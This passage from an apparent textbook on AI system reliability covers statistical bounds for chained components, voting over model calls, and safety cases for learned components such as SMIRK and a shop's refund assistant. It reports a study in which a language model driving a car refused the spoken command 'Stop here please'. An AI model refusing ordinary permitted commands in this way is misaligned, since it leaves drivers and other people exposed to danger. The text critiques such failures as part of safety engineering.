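The linear program extends the same reasoning to more components. Four components have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The program finds the lowest probability that all four succeed, among all the ways of assigning probabilities to these patterns that fit the measurements within sampling error. The number of patterns doubles with each added component, so the method is impractical for a chain of fifty.

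On real data from four copies of one model, all four succeeded in 53.3% of 717 tasks. Using the results for individual copies and pairs, the linear program gave a lower limit of only 24.6% with 95% confidence. Adding the results for each group of three raised this limit to 41.2%. If the shop has run all the components together, it can get a higher limit by counting how often all of them succeeded. Here, the usual method for a single success rate gives a lower limit of about 50%. The linear program is useful when no such full run exists.

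A common alternative is to fit a standard statistical model of dependence to the pair results. For the three-component example, the usual model estimates that all three succeed 39.2% of the time, but the same measurements are also consistent with 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues repeatedly simulated a system whose true rate was 33% and calculated a 95% lower limit from the fitted model each time. With 250 runs per test, the limit was at or below the true rate in only 36% of the simulations. With 2,000 runs, this fell to 1%, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

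### A million steps without an error

Long chains of model calls can succeed despite these results. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed one with gpt-4.1-mini, which was a small model even at the time.

They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves ($2^{20}-1$). The models made roughly one error per 1,000 steps. At that rate, a single attempt would contain about 1,050 errors, and the chance of an error-free attempt is effectively zero.

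Each step was a separate call. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each call until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other.

#### The success rate of a vote

To see how well this works, suppose there are only two possible answers. Each vote is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A vote that the right answer wins with $w$ wrong votes along the way must contain $w+k$ right ones, so any particular sequence of this kind has probability

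$$p^{\,w+k}(1-p)^{w}$$

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer wins the new sequence, which has probability $p^{\,w}(1-p)^{w+k}$. The original sequence is more likely by a factor of $\big(p/(1-p)\big)^k$, whatever the value of $w$. Every sequence that the right answer wins has such a mirror image, so the same factor applies to the overall chances of winning. One of the two answers eventually wins, so those chances add up to 1, which gives

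$$\Pr[\text{right answer wins}] = \frac{1}{1+r^k} \quad \text{with } r = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a chain of $s$ steps, raising this to the power $s$ gives the probability that every step is right. The table uses $p = 0.999$ and the 1,048,575 steps of the puzzle.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong result per step | Chance that all steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
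| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly. Most steps needed only three votes. Increasing the lead by one vote makes errors about 1,000 times rarer at this value of $p$, so a much longer chain would need only slightly more voting per step.

#### Why the puzzle suited the method

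Every step was tiny, and the prompt included a strategy that determined the correct move, so the model only had to follow instructions. Each step had one right answer, and software could compare answers character by character. The researchers could calculate all the correct moves beforehand, so they knew the error rate before choosing $k$. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle.

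The errors also seemed largely uncorrelated. In two runs over the same 10,000 random steps, the model got no step wrong both times. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, so this is good evidence against a 90% overlap. It is much weaker evidence for independence, because if each error had a 10% chance of being repeated, the runs would still share no errors about a third of the time.

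The full run contained some correlated errors. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than they would have been if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The researchers reduced these correlated errors by discarding every answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers usually came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong. Repairing badly formatted answers, as many systems do, led to more correlated errors than discarding them.

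In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model split up the task itself and vote on how to split it as well as on the answers. It solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that the method works beyond the puzzle, but multiplication, like the puzzle, has one right answer and an obvious way to check it.

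Refund decisions are less suitable for voting because the model may repeatedly misread the same message. Suppose it misreads "stopped working after a while" in 60% of runs, so $p = 0.4$. With a required lead of three votes, the right decision wins only 23% of the time, compared with 40% when asking once. Voting reduces only random errors, so before paying for three times as many calls, the shop should check its repeated test runs to see how many errors recur every time.

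The same distinction probably explains why two experiments with repeated copies of one model gave such different results. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a model that failed more than a third of its tasks, most likely because it misunderstood many of them in the same way each time. Meyerson and colleagues used a model that could nearly always do the step and made occasional mistakes. Randomness in sampling doesn't explain the difference, since both groups used low temperatures.

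### Combining tests with proofs

Testing a whole system usually takes fewer trials than testing its stages separately. The shop needs 299 error-free trials of the whole assistant to show, with 95% confidence, that the assistant errs less than 1% of the time. To reach the same conclusion by testing four stages separately, without assuming independence, the shop has to show that each stage errs less than 0.25% of the time. That takes about 1,750 error-free trials per stage, because each stage must also be tested at a higher confidence level to keep 95% confidence in the combined conclusion.

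Gathering evidence about each component separately is still worthwhile if some stages are ordinary code that engineers can prove correct, or if one component changes often and the others do not. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines such evidence. The engineer tests each component's contract in simulation, proves it mathematically or assumes it for a stated reason, and the tool then calculates a minimum reliability for the whole system.

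Their main example is an emergency-braking system for a car. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance to the car in front, and the system uses the median of the three estimates. If the distance is too short, the control software brakes fully. The evidence comes from several places:

- The engineers prove that the control software always brakes when the estimated distance is below the limit.
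- They assume, based on outside testing, that full braking slows the car by a given amount in at least 99% of cases. They have 99.9% confidence in this figure.
- The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's in air without rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the engineers prove that the median is accurate too. With two of three estimates close to the true distance, the middle one must also be close, whatever the camera reports.
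- In all other conditions, the engineers test the sensors together in simulation.

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, ScenicProver concludes that both hold with probability at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

This is the chain bound for two components, so it needs no assumption about whether they fail together. The tool also multiplies the confidence levels, which requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. Suppose the sensors are accurate in at least 98% of runs, with 99% confidence. Combined with the 99% for braking, which has 99.9% confidence, this gives at least 97%, with a confidence of 0.99 × 0.999, or 98.9%. The proof of the control software counts as 100%, so it doesn't lower the result.

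For the sensors, the tool does not have to test conditions that the proof already covers. If these account for 80% of runs, and the sensors are accurate in at least 97% of the rest, the overall figure is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.97 = 0.994$$

Vin and colleagues report that in this example and one with a drone, combining proofs and tests gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. Both examples are simplified. The guarantees apply to the simulated system, and only if the manufacturers' figures are right.

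The shop could combine its own evidence in the same way. It can prove that the payment code enforces the price cap, test that the refund model is right in at least 99% of cases, and assume that the order database is correct in at least 99.9%. All three then hold in at least 98.9% of cases. If the supplier replaces the model, the shop has to retest only the model, provided the new version doesn't change what the other components receive.

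#### One run is one sample

The confidence calculation also needs independent trials, and the steps within a run are not independent. In ScenicProver, a sample is a complete simulated drive with its own starting conditions. Each step of the drive depends on the one before, because the cars continue from where they were, the components keep their memory, and snow at the first step will probably last through the next 599.

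Suppose a tester simulates 100 drives of 600 steps each and sees no sensor error. If she treats the 60,000 steps as independent, she can claim with 95% confidence that the sensors are wrong less than 0.005% of the time. But suppose one drive in 50 takes place in weather that blinds the sensors throughout. The sensors are then wrong 2% of the time, which is 400 times the limit she claimed, and there is a 13% chance that none of her 100 drives includes such weather.

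The shop should likewise count a refund conversation with ten messages as one trial, because if the model misunderstands which kettle the customer means in the first message, it may get all ten replies wrong.

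## Making the safety case from component evidence

The refund assistant's parts now have proofs, test results and assumptions attached to them, but the shop cannot use any one of these alone to decide whether to switch the assistant on. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power combine such material in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators or independent assessors usually read it before the system goes into service. When the main risk is to money rather than people, engineers tend to call it an assurance case, but it has the same parts.

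### What a safety case consists of

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true or false statement about a property of something. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim. The argument usually also relies on unproven assumptions.

Suppose the shop claims that its model gets at most 1% of approvals and refusals wrong. Its evidence is a test on 1,000 past messages, in which the model made three errors. The argument is the earlier calculation, which puts the error rate at no more than 0.77% with 95% confidence. The main assumption is that future messages will resemble past ones. If the shop starts selling garden furniture, the test result no longer supports the claim, although it is still true of the messages tested.

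Many safety standards use a checklist instead. They assign a function a higher safety integrity level the more dangerous its failure would be, and list the measures that developers must apply at each level. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, doubt that this can work for learned components. The standards' numerical targets cover only random hardware faults, so there is no stated level of effectiveness that the software measures have to reach. Learned components would miss those targets anyway. At the highest level, a function may fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 uses, while models for common classification tasks generally err once in 10 to 1,000. Adler and Klaes therefore want developers to argue, for each system, that the measures they chose are sufficient.

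They also want suppliers to write a case for each component, so that a manufacturer can build on it. Their example is a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. It assumes that its input data is correct, which another component's case can support. If it uses an infrared camera, it also assumes that the worker's body heat is detectable through clothing. No other component can guarantee that, so the manufacturer has to restrict what workers wear. This works like the assume-guarantee contracts described earlier, except that each guarantee comes with the reasons for believing it.

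### Components built for no particular system

Safety engineers already have rules for components developed without knowledge of the final system. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier records what it assumes about the element's safety requirements and the rest of the vehicle. The carmaker must then confirm that these assumptions hold in its design. If one does not, someone must change the element or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

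McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, report that making a safety case from component evidence is difficult even for hardware. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have a motor on every wheel, one on the rear axle plus one on each front wheel, or motors only at the back. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which is more work than analysing one actual design.

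The supplier of a general-purpose language model may publish rules of use and test results, but it does not normally state safety requirements that the model meets under listed assumptions. To do that, it would have to consider refunds, medical letters, ship navigation and everything else its customers might try. The shop therefore has no supplier assumptions to validate and must write its own.

The category "software of unknown provenance" in the medical standard IEC 62304 seems to fit better. It covers software that was not developed for use in a medical device, or whose development records are inadequate. A manufacturer may use such software, but must meet several requirements if a failure could injure someone. The table compares how an ordinary database library and a rented language model would meet them.

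| Demand on the manufacturer | Database library | Rented language model |
|---|---|---|
| State what the device needs the software to do | Straightforward | Possible, if the requirements include rates |
| Identify the exact version | A version number is enough | A dated name helps, but hardware and filters may still change |
| Check the supplier's published list of known faults | The list has separate, numbered bugs | Most errors have no separate cause that anyone could list |
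| Assess each update | Release notes describe the changes | The notes rarely say which decisions will change |

A device manufacturer could meet the first two demands reasonably well. It would have to replace the other two with its own tests.

### AMLAS: a case for a learned component

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. They wrote it mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples and then stop training. It has six stages, and each ends with a piece of the argument:

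1. In scoping, engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements the component has to meet. The requirement can be less strict if a person or an ordinary component can catch its mistakes.
2. In the requirements stage, they translate these into quantities that somebody can measure on a model. These must cover both performance and robustness, which means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. The engineers also consider which errors matter most. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70.
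3. In data management, they specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting kidney failure whose training data were 93.6% male, although hospitals would use it for women too. The data go into three separate sets, for development, internal testing and verification.
4. In model learning, developers create the model, record why they chose its type and settings, and try it on the internal test set.
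5. In verification, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement, using data the developers have not seen.
6. In deployment, engineers install the model in the system, test realistic scenarios and plan for the errors they expect. They also monitor the assumptions. If a car's pedestrian detector works only in daylight, for example, the car has to measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

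Engineers have to repeat the deployment stage every time they update the component.

The shop can carry out the first two stages and the last two. But the supplier did the training, for no particular use, and the shop can't see the training data or the reasons for the supplier's choices. AMLAS uses evidence about data and training to increase confidence in the test results, so the shop has to make its case without that evidence.

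### SMIRK: one published case in full

Published safety cases are rare because companies usually keep theirs confidential. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency brake for cars, and released the code, the data and all 34 documents the method prescribes. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever installing it in a real vehicle.

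The radar looks for objects that the car would hit in less than four seconds. When it finds one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks the result, using a second network that rejects images unlike the training data and a few ordinary rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes with full force.

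#### Requirements and operating conditions

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

SMIRK's operating conditions are narrow. It drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, not people sitting or lying on the road.

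The simulator offered eight human figures. The team trained the network on three, used two for internal tests and kept three for the final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. Each figure appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, distances and directions. Cubes, cones and other shapes served as objects that should not trigger the brake.

#### Results

The table gives the verification results for four of the six performance requirements. The network easily met the other two. Its largest error in locating a pedestrian was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and it ran about twice as fast as required.

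| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as specified, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

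The network alone failed the limit on false detections, so SMIRK needs the cage. Borg and colleagues conclude that with the cage it meets every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The specification requires that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail. SMIRK's failure rate is 2.3%, which passes only because the results use a limit of 3%.

The averages also don't show that most of the misses the cage added were of one figure, the road worker. Across all distances, he accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 added misses, and his miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. The three training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the cage probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. The cage worked as its designers intended, but road workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a country road. SMIRK also missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians,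 and the team recorded this in its log of expected errors.

The figures also have smaller problems. The 94.4% is a share of all images, including those without a pedestrian, and leaving these out raises it to 98.0%. The 208,884 verification images come from fewer than 2,000 simulated scenes, so they are equivalent to far fewer independent trials.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hit him at almost full speed. Both still counted as passes, because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid a collision. SMIRK never braked in 13 scenarios with other objects, or when the team repeated them with small random changes. Even if these 26 runs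 were a random sample, they would rule out only ghost-braking rates above about 11%.

#### What the case supports

The evidence supports the modest claim that SMIRK usually recognises simulated pedestrians under ideal conditions. It is weak evidence of how SMIRK would perform on real roads. Nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless a developer puts it there, so the network never had to ignore a bush or a road sign. The team also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape the same simple spherical signature, and acknowledges that better signatures might have changed the results.

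Readers can find the conflicting limits and the road worker only because the team published so much. An auditor would also want to know which partner contributed what, but the project largely removed that record because the industrial partners feared liability.

### Evidence about a model and evidence about its use

Unlike SMIRK's developers, the developer of a general-purpose model does not know what it will be used for, and collects different evidence. This evidence is about what McDermid and colleagues call upstream safety, which concerns what a model can do anywhere, such as help somebody make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Downstream safety concerns one system in the place where it is used. A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, needs limits on its force because it touches frail people. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, who need a way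 to disable the robot before they start work.

Upstream evidence therefore can't replace testing the model in use. Evidence that a supplier's model refuses to help with weapons doesn't show how it will handle questions about kettles. But upstream evidence can suggest what to test. If the supplier reports that its model tends to give in to users who insist, the shop can list as a hazard that customers obtain refunds by repeating their demand, and add repeated demands to its tests. McDermid and colleagues also suggest examining a model's protective layers for common mode failures, in which several layers fail in the same way at the same time.

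#### A language model that drives

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tried to connect the two kinds of evidence for a car. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes the driver's speech and uses a language model to select a command for the vehicle. They ran it in a test set-up with four models, using 30 spoken commands for each.

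When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. The other three models complied. Refusing a request to stop a car is dangerous, even though refusing doubtful requests may look cautious in a general test. In another case, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but the transcription was empty and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change to the left lane.

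Delay was also a problem. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average from speech to command, and a car at 100 km/h travels 86 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds.

The models agreed with a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases, but this does not measure correctness. For "Please speed up", the rule chose a change to the left lane, and all four models agreed. The study used 30 commands per model, which is enough to show that these failures can happen but too few to show how often. GPT-3.5 Turbo was very old by June 2026, and newer models may be less likely to refuse to stop.

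The more lasting result is Feakins and colleagues' safety argument, which they had to leave unfinished. They found no tested way to choose a general model for a particular vehicle, and it was unclear how a safety monitor for the model's decisions would work. The carmaker can't inspect the training data or make precise changes to the model. Much of its control over the model comes from written instructions, which few people have tested in safety-critical settings.

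### What sector standards cover

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, on road vehicles and artificial intelligence, which ISO published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must later revise, convert or withdraw. According to Feakins and colleagues, it has only a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as AI behaviour that matches human values and what people intend the system to do. One of its suggestions is to train the model on human feedback, but this is expensive and generally only the supplier can do it.

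Aviation authorities have started with models that stay fixed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap treats systems that have finished learning separately from those that learn in operation. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. It began consulting on formal rules in November 2025. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint development standard, which also begins with models trained in advance on labelled data. None of these approaches suits a rented language model well, because its supplier can change it.

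The National Academies' 2025 report on machine learning in safety-critical applications notes that machine-learning researchers mostly measure average performance on standard data, while safety engineers look for the rare failure that causes harm. The report calls for research and standards that bring the two fields together. In SMIRK, a small example of why this matters, average performance looked acceptable but the misses were concentrated on one figure.

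### The top of a refund case

The shop's main claim has to include its limits. It could read, "The assistant is acceptable for refunds on the tested types of order, with this dated model version, prompt version 12 and policy version 7." The table breaks this into five claims. The results are invented but consistent with the earlier numbers.

| Claim | Rests on | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
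| C1. Refunds on an order never exceed the price paid | Constraint | Staff tried to refund €81 on an €80 order, to refund it twice and to bypass the payment routine, and failed each time | The database holds the right price, and the model has no other way to give money away |
| C2. At most 1% of approvals and refusals are wrong | Testing | 3 errors in 1,000 past messages | New messages resemble old ones, and staff apply the policy correctly |
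| C3. Automatic refunds cost at most €4,000 a day | Constraint | The counter stopped a trial run at the limit | All payments pass through the counter |
| C4. An outsider can reconstruct at least 97% of refusals | Audit | Staff found complete records for 100 random refusal emails | The shop keeps records as long as customers can complain |
| C5. Staff can take over within a day | Testing | On a trial day without the model, staff decided 300 cases in 25 hours of work | No more than 300 requests arrive in a day |

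The claims do not need to be equally certain. If C2 is false because customers have changed, C1 and C3 still limit the shop's losses. But a customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses is protected only by C2, and by C4 if she complains. An assessor who cares about customers should therefore spend most of their time examining the test.

The figure in C4 is 97% because 100 complete records out of 100 support no higher figure at 95% confidence. The shop's evidence would not support a claim that an outsider can reconstruct every refusal.

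### Replacing the model

Suppose the supplier retires the model and the shop moves to its successor.

| Claim | After the change | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Price cap | Survives | Repeat the forbidden payments using the new model's tools and login |
| C2. Error rate | Lapses | Test the new model on fresh messages |
| C3. Daily limit | Survives | Confirm that the new model has no other route to payment |
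| C4. Records | Survives for old decisions only | Check the records of 100 new refusals |
| C5. Takeover by staff | Survives | Nothing, unless the new model refers more cases to staff |

C1 and C3 still hold because ordinary code enforces them whatever the model proposes. C2 no longer has support because its evidence is about a model the shop has stopped using. The estimate of how well the second model catches errors no longer applies either, even though that model hasn't changed. Staff measured it on the old model's mistakes, and the new model may make different ones that the second model can't detect.

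The shop can get a first result with little work, because staff have already recorded the right decisions for the 1,000 old messages and code can compare most of the new model's answers with them. If somebody then adjusts the prompt to those messages, the shop needs fresh ones to test it. In the meantime, the shop can try the new model on live cases without acting on its proposals, which AMLAS calls a shadow deployment.

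All this assumes the shop knows about the change. Lee and colleagues note that a traditional safety case relies on freezing the system after approval, which an owner can't do when a third party updates the model. The shop should therefore state in its case how often staff rerun the test to catch an unannounced change, and who would switch the assistant off if they found one.

#### Approving changes in advance

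Medical regulators have faced the same problem. A December 2022 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The agency's guidance for devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

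The EU AI Act has a narrower provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. If the provider described a change at the first assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require another assessment.

The shop could write its own plan that permits only a move to a newer dated version from the same supplier, with the same tools. The new version must make at most four errors on 1,000 fresh messages, and staff must repeat the payment attempts and the check of records. If the new version fails, staff decide the cases until the shop has one that passes. The plan should also limit the number of retests.

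The comparison with medical devices is weaker than it looks, because a manufacturer that retrains its own model decides when to do so and can say what data it will add. The shop can describe its test in advance, but it cannot describe the change, which the supplier designs for other purposes. Under the American guidance, changes should be specific and verifiable. A regulator that applied it strictly would probably accept a retrained X-ray classifier more readily than a new general-purpose model.

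### Objections to safety cases

#### The authors want to persuade

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise, because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway.

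Independent assessors are the usual answer, but they need a reason to look for faults and the access to find them. Authors can also show where their argument has gaps. Feakins and colleagues cite a question from the standard for diagramming safety arguments, "What if I can't convince myself", and mark the unfinished parts of their own argument as incomplete. The shop could go further and write down, before each test, which result would make it give up the claim. If SMIRK's team had set a single limit for missed sequences before testing, nobody could have judged the result against a different limit afterwards.

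#### Nobody can calculate the overall confidence

Testing the model on the 1,000 messages gives 95% confidence in a statement about its error rate on similar messages. That figure doesn't cover the assumption that next year's customers will write in the same way. Somebody could assign that assumption 90% confidence and combine the two figures, but the result would be a guess, because the 90% didn't come from the test.

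This is a good reason not to put a single number on the whole case, and the shop can still decide without one. It can report statistical confidence where a test produced it, and for each assumption name an observation that would refute it, such as a rise in the share of unusual messages. It can also compare the assistant with the existing system, which AMLAS lists as one source for deciding how much risk to accept. If staff get 2% of refunds wrong, an assistant with an uncertain error rate of about 1% is easier to justify. But average error rates are not enough to decide on, because staff make scattered mistakes, while a model may refuse the same kind of customer every time.

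#### The list of hazards may be incomplete

A safety case can be correct in every step and still leave out the hazard that causes the accident. AMLAS does not protect against this, because its argument starts from the assumption that engineers have already defined the safety requirements correctly. The refund case has such a gap, since all five claims can be true while customers keep the kettles they promised to send back, as in the earlier example.

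Safety engineers reduce the problem with methods such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they ask what would happen if each step of a process came too early, too late, in the wrong amount or not at all. At the shop, asking what happens if the payment comes before the return would have revealed the missing kettle. Asking what happens if the transcription is empty would have revealed the empty command in Talk2Drive. The method can't show that a list of hazards is complete, so engineers also have to add hazards they discover in use. The shop would add a sixth claim, that it never closes a case while the customer owes it a return, and enforce this in the returns software.
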